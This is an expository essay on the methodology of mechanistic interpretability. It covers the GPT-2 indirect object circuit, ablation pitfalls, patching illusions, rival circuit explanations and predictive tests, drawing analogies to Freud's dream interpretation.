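Completing the sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, and the circuit for this task is the most studied in any language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it in GPT-2 small, as reported in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

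| Group of heads | What they do with the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction | Use that record at the second "John" to signal a repeat and where the name first appeared |
| Duplicate-token | Send the same signal by matching the second "John" with the first |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
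| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers |

Together the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's signal only along a chosen route. Their corrupted sentences used three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition that identifies the answer.

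Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the other one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits, or odds of about 35 to 1. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, probably because of different prompts or stricter scoring.) When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the average fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They did not ablate the network's other main components, the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model couldn't do the task.

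A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. By this measure the less complete explanation was better, so Wang and colleagues also tested completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the effects. The effects were roughly equal for random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, nearly the model's entire preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues say that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

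They also used the circuit to find sentences that would cause the model to make mistakes. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John.

Later studies mostly support the outline but complicate the details. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study the task and largely agreed with the head-level account. But it found somewhat different mechanisms for sentences that begin "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", which earlier work had treated alike. Other researchers found that the two S-inhibition heads in one layer contributed most to the position signal there, but that no single head's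 activation was enough to change the model's answer as the algorithm predicted. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines the circuit on new prompt formats and notes that researchers had seldom tried circuits outside the format they used to find them.

### From making a difference to doing a job

The usual inference from such experiments has three premises:

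1. Changing the part changes the behaviour.
2. If changing the part changes the behaviour, the part contributes to it when the network runs normally.
3. If the part contributes, it does so by doing what its label says.

The conclusion is that the part does what its label says. Only the first premise reports what the experiment found.

An intervention that puts the network into a state it never reaches by itself can't be assumed to show what a part does when the network runs normally. The behaviour may change because of that state, even if the part is usually idle.

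The assumption about labels can fail even when the part is a real cause. GPT-2 small does badly on the task without its first MLP layer, but nobody would say that the layer's function is to find indirect objects. A label can also be right in one setting and wrong in another. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit they signal a position. In the translation example from Lee and colleagues, a neuron does produce the masculine form, but the dispute is over whether it responds to doctors or to men.

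A more specific intervention can test a label. Wang and colleagues thought the induction and duplicate-token heads mainly send later heads the position where the repeated name first appeared, not the name itself. They patched in activations from sentences with the name in a different position, and the model's preference dropped almost as much as when they disrupted the S-inhibition heads directly. With a different name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% as large. For the name movers, they simulated a head attending to a single name and checked whether that name was among its five strongest outputs. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

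If changing a part doesn't affect the behaviour, the part may still be a cause, because something else may have compensated for the change.

### Backups and counterweights

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over the copying. Anyone who had ablated the name movers first and stopped there would have concluded that they hardly mattered. The researchers guessed that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

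Other models also seem to carry the information in more than one place. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested six models, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In five of them, removing the relevant activations at the second "John" left the score between 0.76 and 0.88, and removing those at the end of the sentence left it between 0.72 and 0.97. Removing both lowered it to 0.55 or less. The exception was GPT-2 small, where removing the activations at the second "John" alone was enough.

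It is natural to think of a backup as something that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied models that judge whether a statement is true, and varied the strength of the main signal, λ, in steps. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. The support that another part gives to the right answer was close to a straight line,

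support = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that part. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. When the signal is normal, the part's support is 1 − 2 = −1, so it works against the right answer. When researchers remove the signal, its support is 1, and it looks like a backup coming to the rescue. But the part has responded to the signal in the same way throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

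A part that switched on would instead stay level and then rise. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others to within about 9% of each part's range. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 parts in four models. Of these, 68 clearly depended on the main signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the indirect object circuit, their intervention could reach ten heads, and the seven that fitted the line were all counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues concede that another smooth curve might fit as well, and the other three heads remain unexplained. Still, "backup" now seems a doubtful name for at least some of these heads, although the ablation results behind it were correct.

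Ablation can push a network into an unnatural state, as the same scale shows. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin. Setting it to 4 removes the information about which statement the model was given. Setting it to 0 puts it at −4 on a scale where 5 is +1 and 3 is −1. That is four times as far toward "false" as its value for a real false statement, and any counterweight will respond to it. Mean ablation comes closer to 4 on average, but can still be far off for a particular pair.

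Researchers can remove a suspected backup component, and they can also vary the strength of an intervention. Varying the strength is better than a single ablation at distinguishing a component that switches a behavior on or off from one that counterbalances other components.

### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

Researchers can also patch a single direction in a part's activations and leave the rest unchanged. This is more precise, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can create the effect it seems to reveal.

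They illustrate this with a network that has three internal units and simply copies its input:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always zero. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output. An input of 1 gives the units (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

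Next, we patch from the second run into the first, along the direction that moves h₁ and h₂ equally. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds the average, 2, to each. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used a difference in h₁, which the output ignores, to activate h₂, which is normally silent. This makes it look, misleadingly, as if the direction carried the input.

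Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, where the researchers searched automatically for the direction that best carries the position of the names. They looked first in one MLP layer, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP layer has 3,072 internal numbers but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect anything later. The researchers then removed the ineffective part of each direction and patched again.

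| What they patched | Average fall in preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% (it rose) | 0% |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ineffective portion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ineffective portion | 127.5% | 63.1% |

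Removing something that has no effect should change nothing. It changed little in the residual stream, but in the MLP layer it removed most of the intervention's effect. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion, and they think it also explains why editing a fact can succeed in a layer that doesn't store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such effects as discoveries about how networks spread information across many units. They also argue that the test for illusions mislabels real causes as illusions. When they removed the ineffective portion of the third unit's direction in the three-unit network, the patch moved the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

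Wu and colleagues' figure depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than before. Makelov and colleagues restored it to full length when they ran the test, and doing so here moves the output to 5. But the misleading direction then moves the output to 5 as well, because this network has only one direction that affects its output. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in the toy network, though not for the reason they give. GPT-2's MLP layer has hundreds of directions that affect its output, so the test can still be informative there.

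Wu and colleagues also call the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They read an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and warn that a percentage fall can exaggerate an effect. If a model's confidence in the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, its preference would fall by about half, but its answer would not change. They are right about percentages, but GPT-2 starts with a strong preference, at average odds of 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect even if the answer stays the same.

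The two groups agree on more than their wording suggests. Both find the position signal in the residual stream after the same layer, and hardly any of it in the MLP layers. Makelov and colleagues allow that the MLP layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they find this implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would need such a pair. The remaining disagreement is partly about which question to answer. A patch that activates a normally inactive direction shows what the network would do under that patch, but not how it handles ordinary sentences, which most explanations of circuits are meant to describe.

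### Scores that change with the method

Even when researchers intervene on whole heads, they still have to make choices that affect the score. Wang and colleagues had given the indirect object circuit a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues rescored it, and when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, a method that fits the original hypothesis better, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and sentences that began with the repeated name scored higher than the others.

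The percentage even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.25 ÷ 2.5 = 90%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. On some real sentences the percentage ran into the tens of thousands, so a good average can include many sentences on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

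Some of this variation is harmless because the methods test different things. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests how the model produces one name rather than another. Zero ablation also destroys that information, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Researchers can choose between the two by stating what they want to explain. It is harder to defend the order of averaging this way, or the number of sentences used to compute a mean, which also affected the score. Mahale's later study found that ordinary choices of method can change the circuit itself as well as its score.

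A score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

- The circuit and the full model should outscore each other equally often.
- Once researchers ablate the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
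- Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that researchers have added at random.

Two circuits that researchers had built into small networks passed all three tests, but the indirect object circuit failed all three. It was still more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's connections. Removing about 20% of its connections had little effect. So the circuit is far from arbitrary, but it isn't the exact set of parts that the model uses.

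In the first two tests, passing is weaker evidence than failing. A circuit passes if the data show no clear discrepancy, which is more likely with less data, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often bad circuits pass. They also found that ablating the circuit with activations from altered sentences did more damage than ablating the entire model in the same way, though this didn't happen with zero ablation. The amount of damage alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

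### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers disclose what their causal claims depend on, a practice similar to what economists already expect of one another. Researchers would state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the paper, they would then list their assumptions with the evidence for each, test them or say what finding would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

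Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the proposed circuit includes every causal route, patching doesn't open a route that is normally closed, and the score measures the behaviour that the researchers want to explain. The first can fail because of backup heads, and the second because of the subspace illusion. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that either holds, since the simpler indirect object circuit scored very well even though it left out the backup heads.

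Their evidence that researchers neglect disclosure is weaker than their argument for disclosure. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a second audit of 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section wouldn't normally appear. The coders also often disagreed about what counts as partial disclosure. The proposal is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who didn't list their assumptions but did test whether their circuit was complete and reported that it wasn't.

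Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate. Their best protection is to require authors to name a finding that would count against each assumption. For the assumption that a circuit includes every route, that finding could be a set of heads whose removal badly impairs the circuit but not the model. Wang and colleagues could have written that down before they searched, along with how large a difference between the circuit and the model they would accept.

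## Rival explanations that pass the same tests

The woman who dreamt of the half-empty theatre accepted Freud's account, that she thought she had married too soon, and it may have helped her. But she could have accepted it and benefited from it even if no such thought had produced the dream. The American psychoanalyst Donald Spence named this difference in *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth* (1982). An interpretation has narrative truth if it makes a coherent and satisfying story out of the patient's material, and historical truth if it describes what actually happened. Spence thought analysts often had evidence only for narrative truth, which can still help a patient.

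Several stories can have narrative truth at once. For example, a story about money fits the dreamer's associations about as well as Freud's story about haste. She may have had both thoughts, but anyone who claims that only haste explains the dream needs evidence that conflicts with the money story. Marshall Edelson, a psychoanalyst who defended case studies against Grünbaum in the 1980s, held that clinical material can support an interpretation, but only if the analyst also rules out the plausible alternatives.

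### Fit, certainty and identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could single out its value. Likewise, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests, ignoring differences that everyone agrees don't matter.

Suppose someone wants to know two numbers, x and y, but has an instrument that measures only their sum. After a million readings, they know that the sum is 10, to six decimal places. "x is 3 and y is 7" and "x is 4 and y is 6" both fit every reading, so x and y are not identifiable from these readings. More readings of the sum won't help, because each is equally probable under either explanation (a likelihood ratio of 1). A single rough measurement of x would distinguish the two explanations.

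If a method always returns the same one of several equally good explanations, its results will look stable however often researchers repeat the analysis. Researchers can easily mistake the resulting certainty for identifiability, which means that only one explanation fits the evidence.

### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own tests pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and output 1 if either holds.

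Researchers usually look for a mechanism in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the "where then what" strategy, they first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of the network on its own and keeping the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

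The "what then where" strategy started with the two algorithms above and searched for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A match counted only if the network and the algorithm agreed on every interchange intervention (a swap of activations between runs). The search found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this stricter test couldn't determine which algorithm the network used.

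An appendix to the paper shows how one neuron can have several readings. A circuit in another XOR network has 24 readings, and a certain neuron computes "not both" in half of them and "neither" in the other half. The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. The researcher has to choose the cutoff above which an activation counts as 1, since the network itself has none. If the cutoff is below the middle level, the neuron computes "not both", and if it is above, "neither". A description with three levels would avoid this choice, so part of the ambiguity comes from insisting on logic gates.

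The counts also include some duplicates. The appendix lists these as two different algorithms for the same network:

- NOT (A AND B), combined by AND with (A OR B)
- NOT of: (A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)

The two explanations use the same neurons, and the second is the first with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues meant to treat such relabelled versions as the same explanation, but evidently they counted some separately. On the other hand, they left out readings in which several neurons act as one gate, and in the larger experiments they skipped the densest circuits. The exact totals therefore matter less than the fact that real rivals remain once the duplicates are removed.

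Larger networks had more rival explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the inputs during training roughly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but gave each circuit about seven times as many readings.

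### Do larger networks have the same problem?

Researchers can't list every circuit in a large network, but they can search parts of it for counterexamples to the idea that only one circuit explains its behavior. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different parts and the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale, by contrast, tested whether the rival circuits in GPT-2 small could replace one another and found that they couldn't. This result is encouraging because a test on which two circuits behave differently can help researchers choose between them. If two circuits are interchangeable under every test, the difference between them may not matter.

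The number of rivals can also vary from question to question within one model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical study would report, using language models from three families. Rivals were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks that keep track of whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 are 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carries the running answer has two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So even someone who knew everything a network outputs couldn't tell from that how large its circuit is. These are different networks, though, so they aren't a case of rival explanations of a single network.

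### Maps that can find any algorithm

In the XOR example, each step of an algorithm had to match particular neurons. Larger networks usually spread the information over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are supposed to represent a step in the algorithm. Researchers swap them between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

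Most researchers use only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of a match doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly on these swaps, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
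- In every layer, some activations would make the network give each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that, if the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and produce activations that make the network give that answer.

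The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some, using the Mary-and-John task and the repeated-name algorithm from the last section. Their non-linear maps matched the algorithm both to trained Pythia models and to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The maps for the random models scored 100% on new sentences. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because its fifth condition excludes random models. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, a map for a random network scored over 80%.

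The researchers didn't always find a match. They failed with one of five training runs of Pythia-410M, the largest model they tested, though they suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough. One algorithm for the equality task stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could match that algorithm on 1,000 training examples but not on 1,280,000, probably because the map was too small to handle so many.

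The most informative exception came from testing with names the map had never seen. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names had appeared in training. With unseen names, the researchers could no longer match the random model, but they could still match the trained model perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. So the random model's 100% seems to have depended on what the map had learned about particular names.

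Sutter and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" are logically equivalent but have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to use the first method and another to use the second. Linear maps matched each network perfectly to its own method but scored only about 75% and 65% for the wrong one. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared, so a researcher using them could not have told which method each network had learned.

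### Three choices and two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes what all these searches have in common. Researchers choose which questions an explanation must answer about the network, which explanations to admit as candidates, and how to measure an explanation's errors. Together these choices define an interpretability task. An explanation's score is

L(e) = the average, over the questions, of D(the network's answer, the answer e gives)

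where e is an explanation and D is the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest score, apart from agreed differences. In a swap test, for example, the questions are the swaps, the candidates are the ways of matching the algorithm to activations, and the error is the share of wrong answers. Freud's dream interpretation fixed the second choice fairly tightly, since the answer had to involve a repressed wish, but he never stated the third.

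The paper's Appendix B works through a very small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is "A or B", so either part is enough by itself. The four candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both, and neither. Researchers test each one by setting the parts outside it to 0.

| | Output when X is 0 | Output when X is 1 | Output when X is 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when X is 0 and B is forced to 1 |
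|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns show the usual test of a circuit, which three candidates pass. More ordinary runs would never separate them. Forcing A to 1 eliminates "B alone" and forcing B to 1 eliminates "A alone", which leaves only "both".

If some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but never add new ones. So asking harder questions is the natural remedy when a network has redundant pathways. In this example, though, we knew where the pathways were. In a real network, a backup pathway may matter only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which intervention will reveal it. Méloux and colleagues had already used swaps, and 159 matches still passed. The kind of question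 also matters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely different results for the same neurons.

### Preferring the better explanation

When rival theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one, or the one that ties more facts together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set out to define such preferences precisely for explanations of neural networks. They were responding partly to a case in which two teams had published contradictory mechanisms for the same model on the same task. They call a property an explanatory virtue if it is a reliable sign that an explanation is true.

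One virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects results that might look like coincidences:

co-explanation = log [P(all the results together) ÷ (P(result 1) × P(result 2) × …)]

Each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose that, under the explanation, two results each have a 50% chance but always occur together. The probability of both is then 0.5, and the product of their separate probabilities is 0.25, so the ratio is 2. If the results are independent, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Freud's story about haste benefits from this measure because it connects the tickets with the jewellery, but the story about money also benefits because it connects the seats with the florins.

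Simplicity could mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

log (probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity

An explanation is at a local maximum if no small edit would improve its balance between fit and complexity. Requiring this is a good way to catch explanations that people have patched up with exceptions. But two quite different explanations can each be at a local maximum, so the rule doesn't necessarily choose between them.

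The network with two pathways is a hard case for preferring the simplest explanation. The smallest circuits that pass the ordinary test are "A alone" and "B alone". They are the same size, and because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no preference that treats the parts alike can give a reason to pick one. Worse, preferring the smaller circuit rules out "both", the only explanation that passes the harder tests. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the sparsest circuit left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

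A preference for simplicity can be reasonable, but it works as a prior. Someone who favours the simpler explanation by three to one will still favour it by three to one after seeing any amount of data that both explanations predict equally well. Reporting the preference separately lets readers see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

### Limiting the maps

Sutter and colleagues' results suggest an easier remedy: allow only linear maps. In their test with a known answer, linear maps distinguished the right method from the wrong one. On the Mary-and-John task, the linear maps' scores also rose roughly in step with the model's ability as it trained. But a linear map can miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no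 step in a pretrained large language model's computation was yet known to have one.

Linear maps can still find things that aren't there. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues made up a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which a sentence about a man takes "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are". They trained a map, made of a rotation and a linear adjustment of just two coordinates, to find this rule in Pythia-1B. Swapping the supposed gender variable made the plural verb more likely, as the made-up rule requires.

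The model contains one direction that separates men from women and another that pushes verbs towards the plural. The two are normally unrelated, but the map links them, so a difference along the first causes a shift along the second. The result is close to Makelov and colleagues' illusion, except that both directions can be active in ordinary use.

The second example is more worrying than the gender rule, which nobody would believe, because its explanation is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether the ones column produces a carry. Using a map of the same kind, researchers found a variable that behaved this way. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum lowered the answer by ten. But when they removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. The model hardly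 seems to use those two dimensions to add, unless other parts made up for the loss.

Pure rotations were worse at finding these false variables, so restricting the search to rotations does help. But the paper also proves that rotations can find false variables under stricter conditions. Checking where ordinary inputs lie before any intervention is a better safeguard. In a genuine case of verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the false cases, the two groups were separate but both lay in a neutral area, and only the swap moved them out of it.

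*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Researchers who want to claim a location have to test that claim too.

### Reporting all the survivors

If several explanations survive, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. After the ordinary test of the two-pathway network, researchers would report that either pathway is enough and that the data don't establish more than that. The paper also suggests a Bayesian version, in which researchers give each explanation a prior probability and update it. If the evidence can't separate two explanations, the final probabilities show this.

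A list of 45,543 readings would be useless, but a statement of what all the readings that pass the tests have in common might be useful. In the appendix circuit with 24 readings, one of the two neurons in the first hidden layer computes "not both" and the other computes "neither" under every reading. The readings differ on which neuron computes which, and on what happens in later layers. Someone who needs only the shared part can rely on it as far as the tests support it. The same method would work for dreams. If every plausible reading of the theatre dream includes some dissatisfaction with the marriage, an analyst has better grounds for inferring that dissatisfaction than for conclusions about haste or money.

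A weakness of this approach is that it can only test explanations that somebody thought to include. If researchers consider only explanations that treat neurons as logic gates, every explanation that passes will describe the neurons as logic gates.

### Realists and pragmatists

A realist thinks that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. The best argument for this is that a network, unlike a dream, is a definite calculation whose every step can be inspected. Whether a later layer uses a certain quantity is a matter of fact. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers its theory of how algorithms correspond to networks partly to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. A realist can also point out that many rivals in these experiments disappeared under better tests. Using new names eliminated the match with the random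 model, and forcing A and B eliminated the incomplete circuits. On this view, if several explanations remain, the work isn't finished.

The pragmatist replies that even someone who knows a calculation completely must still choose how to simplify it. People can follow only a handful of interacting parts at once, so a useful explanation has to leave out most of the network, and what it can safely leave out depends on what they want to do. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. There may likewise be no fact about whether the neuron with three levels "really" computes "not both" or "neither". But once someone has fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is an objective matter.

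*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but recommends that everyone check identifiability. For realists it is a precondition, since evidence that fits several algorithms can't show which one is true. Pragmatists also have a reason to care, because people tend to use explanations for purposes they weren't tested for. An engineer who only wants to predict the output of the two-pathway network can use "A alone" and will never be wrong. But if the engineer later removes A to stop the output, the output will continue through B. The pragmatist can fairly answer that the effect of removing A should have been one of the questions tested. But nobody can list every question in advance for a model that people will keep using in new ways, so pragmatists and realists have the same reason to look for tests that distinguish the surviving explanations.

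## Predicting behaviour nobody has yet observed

The engineer who trusted "A alone" could have caught the mistake early by predicting what removing A would do, then testing that prediction when a failure would do no harm. Rival explanations that fit every observation so far often imply different results in new cases, and nobody can adjust an explanation to fit a result they don't have. Lee and colleagues want interpretations to be predictive in this sense. They point out that in machine learning a "prediction" is usually the model's output, whereas a scientific prediction tests the scientist's understanding. They judge that none of four common families of methods is yet falsifiable, reproducible and predictive all at once.

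### Two ways for a result to be new

A result is temporally novel if nobody had observed it at the time of the prediction. It is use-novel if the people who built the explanation didn't use the result to build it. The philosophers Elie Zahar and John Worrall developed the second idea in the 1970s and 1980s, partly to make sense of cases like Mercury. Astronomers had known about the oddity in its orbit since 1859, so it was old news when Einstein explained it in 1915. But he hadn't set any quantity in the theory to make the orbit come out right. (He had used Mercury to check an earlier version, which failed, so the case is a little less clean than it sounds.)

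Whether a result was used to build an explanation matters more than when the result was observed. An explanation built around a result will fit it whether or not the explanation is true, so the fit has a likelihood ratio near 1. If the result wasn't used, a false explanation had a real chance of getting it wrong. Timing is useful mainly because people are bad at remembering what influenced them, but they can't have used a result that didn't exist yet. Preregistration helps for the same reason. Old results are especially risky with an AI labeller, because descriptions of them may have been in its training data, as they were for Claude with the Mary-and-John circuit.

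A result can be new in both senses and still provide almost no evidence for a mechanistic explanation. For example, nobody has seen how GPT-2 will complete a new set of sentences about Mary and John, but anyone who has seen it complete similar ones can make a good guess without knowing about attention heads.

### What a forecast has to beat

To support a claim about a mechanism, a prediction must also be one that someone who had seen only the behaviour wouldn't have made. The behaviour-only baseline is how accurately such a person would predict.

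Suppose an assistant model sometimes leaves the safety warning out of its answers about medicines. One forecaster has read 200 of its answers and noticed that short questions tend to get no warning. A researcher who has studied the model's activations thinks it drops the warning when a feature for "the user is a clinician" is active. Both predict which of 100 new questions will get a warning.

| Kind of question | Number | Behaviour-only forecast | Researcher's forecast | What the model did |
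|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clinical wording | 40 | No warning | No warning | No warning in 36 |
| Long, everyday wording | 40 | Warning | Warning | Warning in 36 |
| Short, everyday wording | 10 | No warning | Warning | Warning in 8 |
| Long, clinical wording | 10 | Warning | No warning | No warning in 7 |

The researcher gets 87 right and the other forecaster 77. Both totals include 72 questions on which they made the same forecast, so only the 20 questions on which their forecasts differed can separate them. The researcher gets 15 of those right and the other forecaster 5.

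A sharper reader of the same 200 answers could have noticed the clinical wording and also scored 87, so even that result isn't evidence for the feature. To show that the activations add something, the researcher needs questions that leave careful readers unsure, such as one from a nurse's son who has picked up some of the vocabulary. Suppose there are 40 of these, and both forecasters now know the clinician rule. The forecaster who sees only the text gets 22 right, and the one who also sees the feature gets 31. They disagree on 15 questions, and the one who sees the feature is right on 12 of them. If the feature added nothing, a split at least that good would happen about 2% of the time. This is decent evidence that the feature carries information the text doesn't make obvious, but the researcher would still have to change the feature to find out whether it causes the omission.

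### What analysts managed to predict

In a 1974 essay comparing Freud with Kepler, the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that the case of the Rat Man contains a clinical test that Freud's theory could have failed. The theory at the time traced obsessional neurosis to sexual activity in early childhood. From the patient's fears about his father and some related material, Freud inferred that the man had committed a sexual misdeed connected with masturbation before the age of six, and that his father had beaten him for it. The patient then told Freud a family story that his father had once beaten him when he was very small, and that he, knowing no swear words, had screamed "You lamp! You towel! You plate!" When the patient asked his mother about it, she said that he had been three or four and had been beaten for biting someone.

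The beating was more than twenty years old and well known in the family, so it wasn't temporally novel. It was use-novel if Freud really hadn't picked up any hint of it. But a guess that a father in Vienna in the early 1880s had at some point beaten his small son would usually have been right. Freud used psychoanalysis to add that the beating was for a sexual offence, and the mother remembered no such offence. Glymour's point still holds, because he wanted to show that Freud's method could produce a result Freud didn't want, but the decisive evidence came from the mother, who wasn't Freud's patient.

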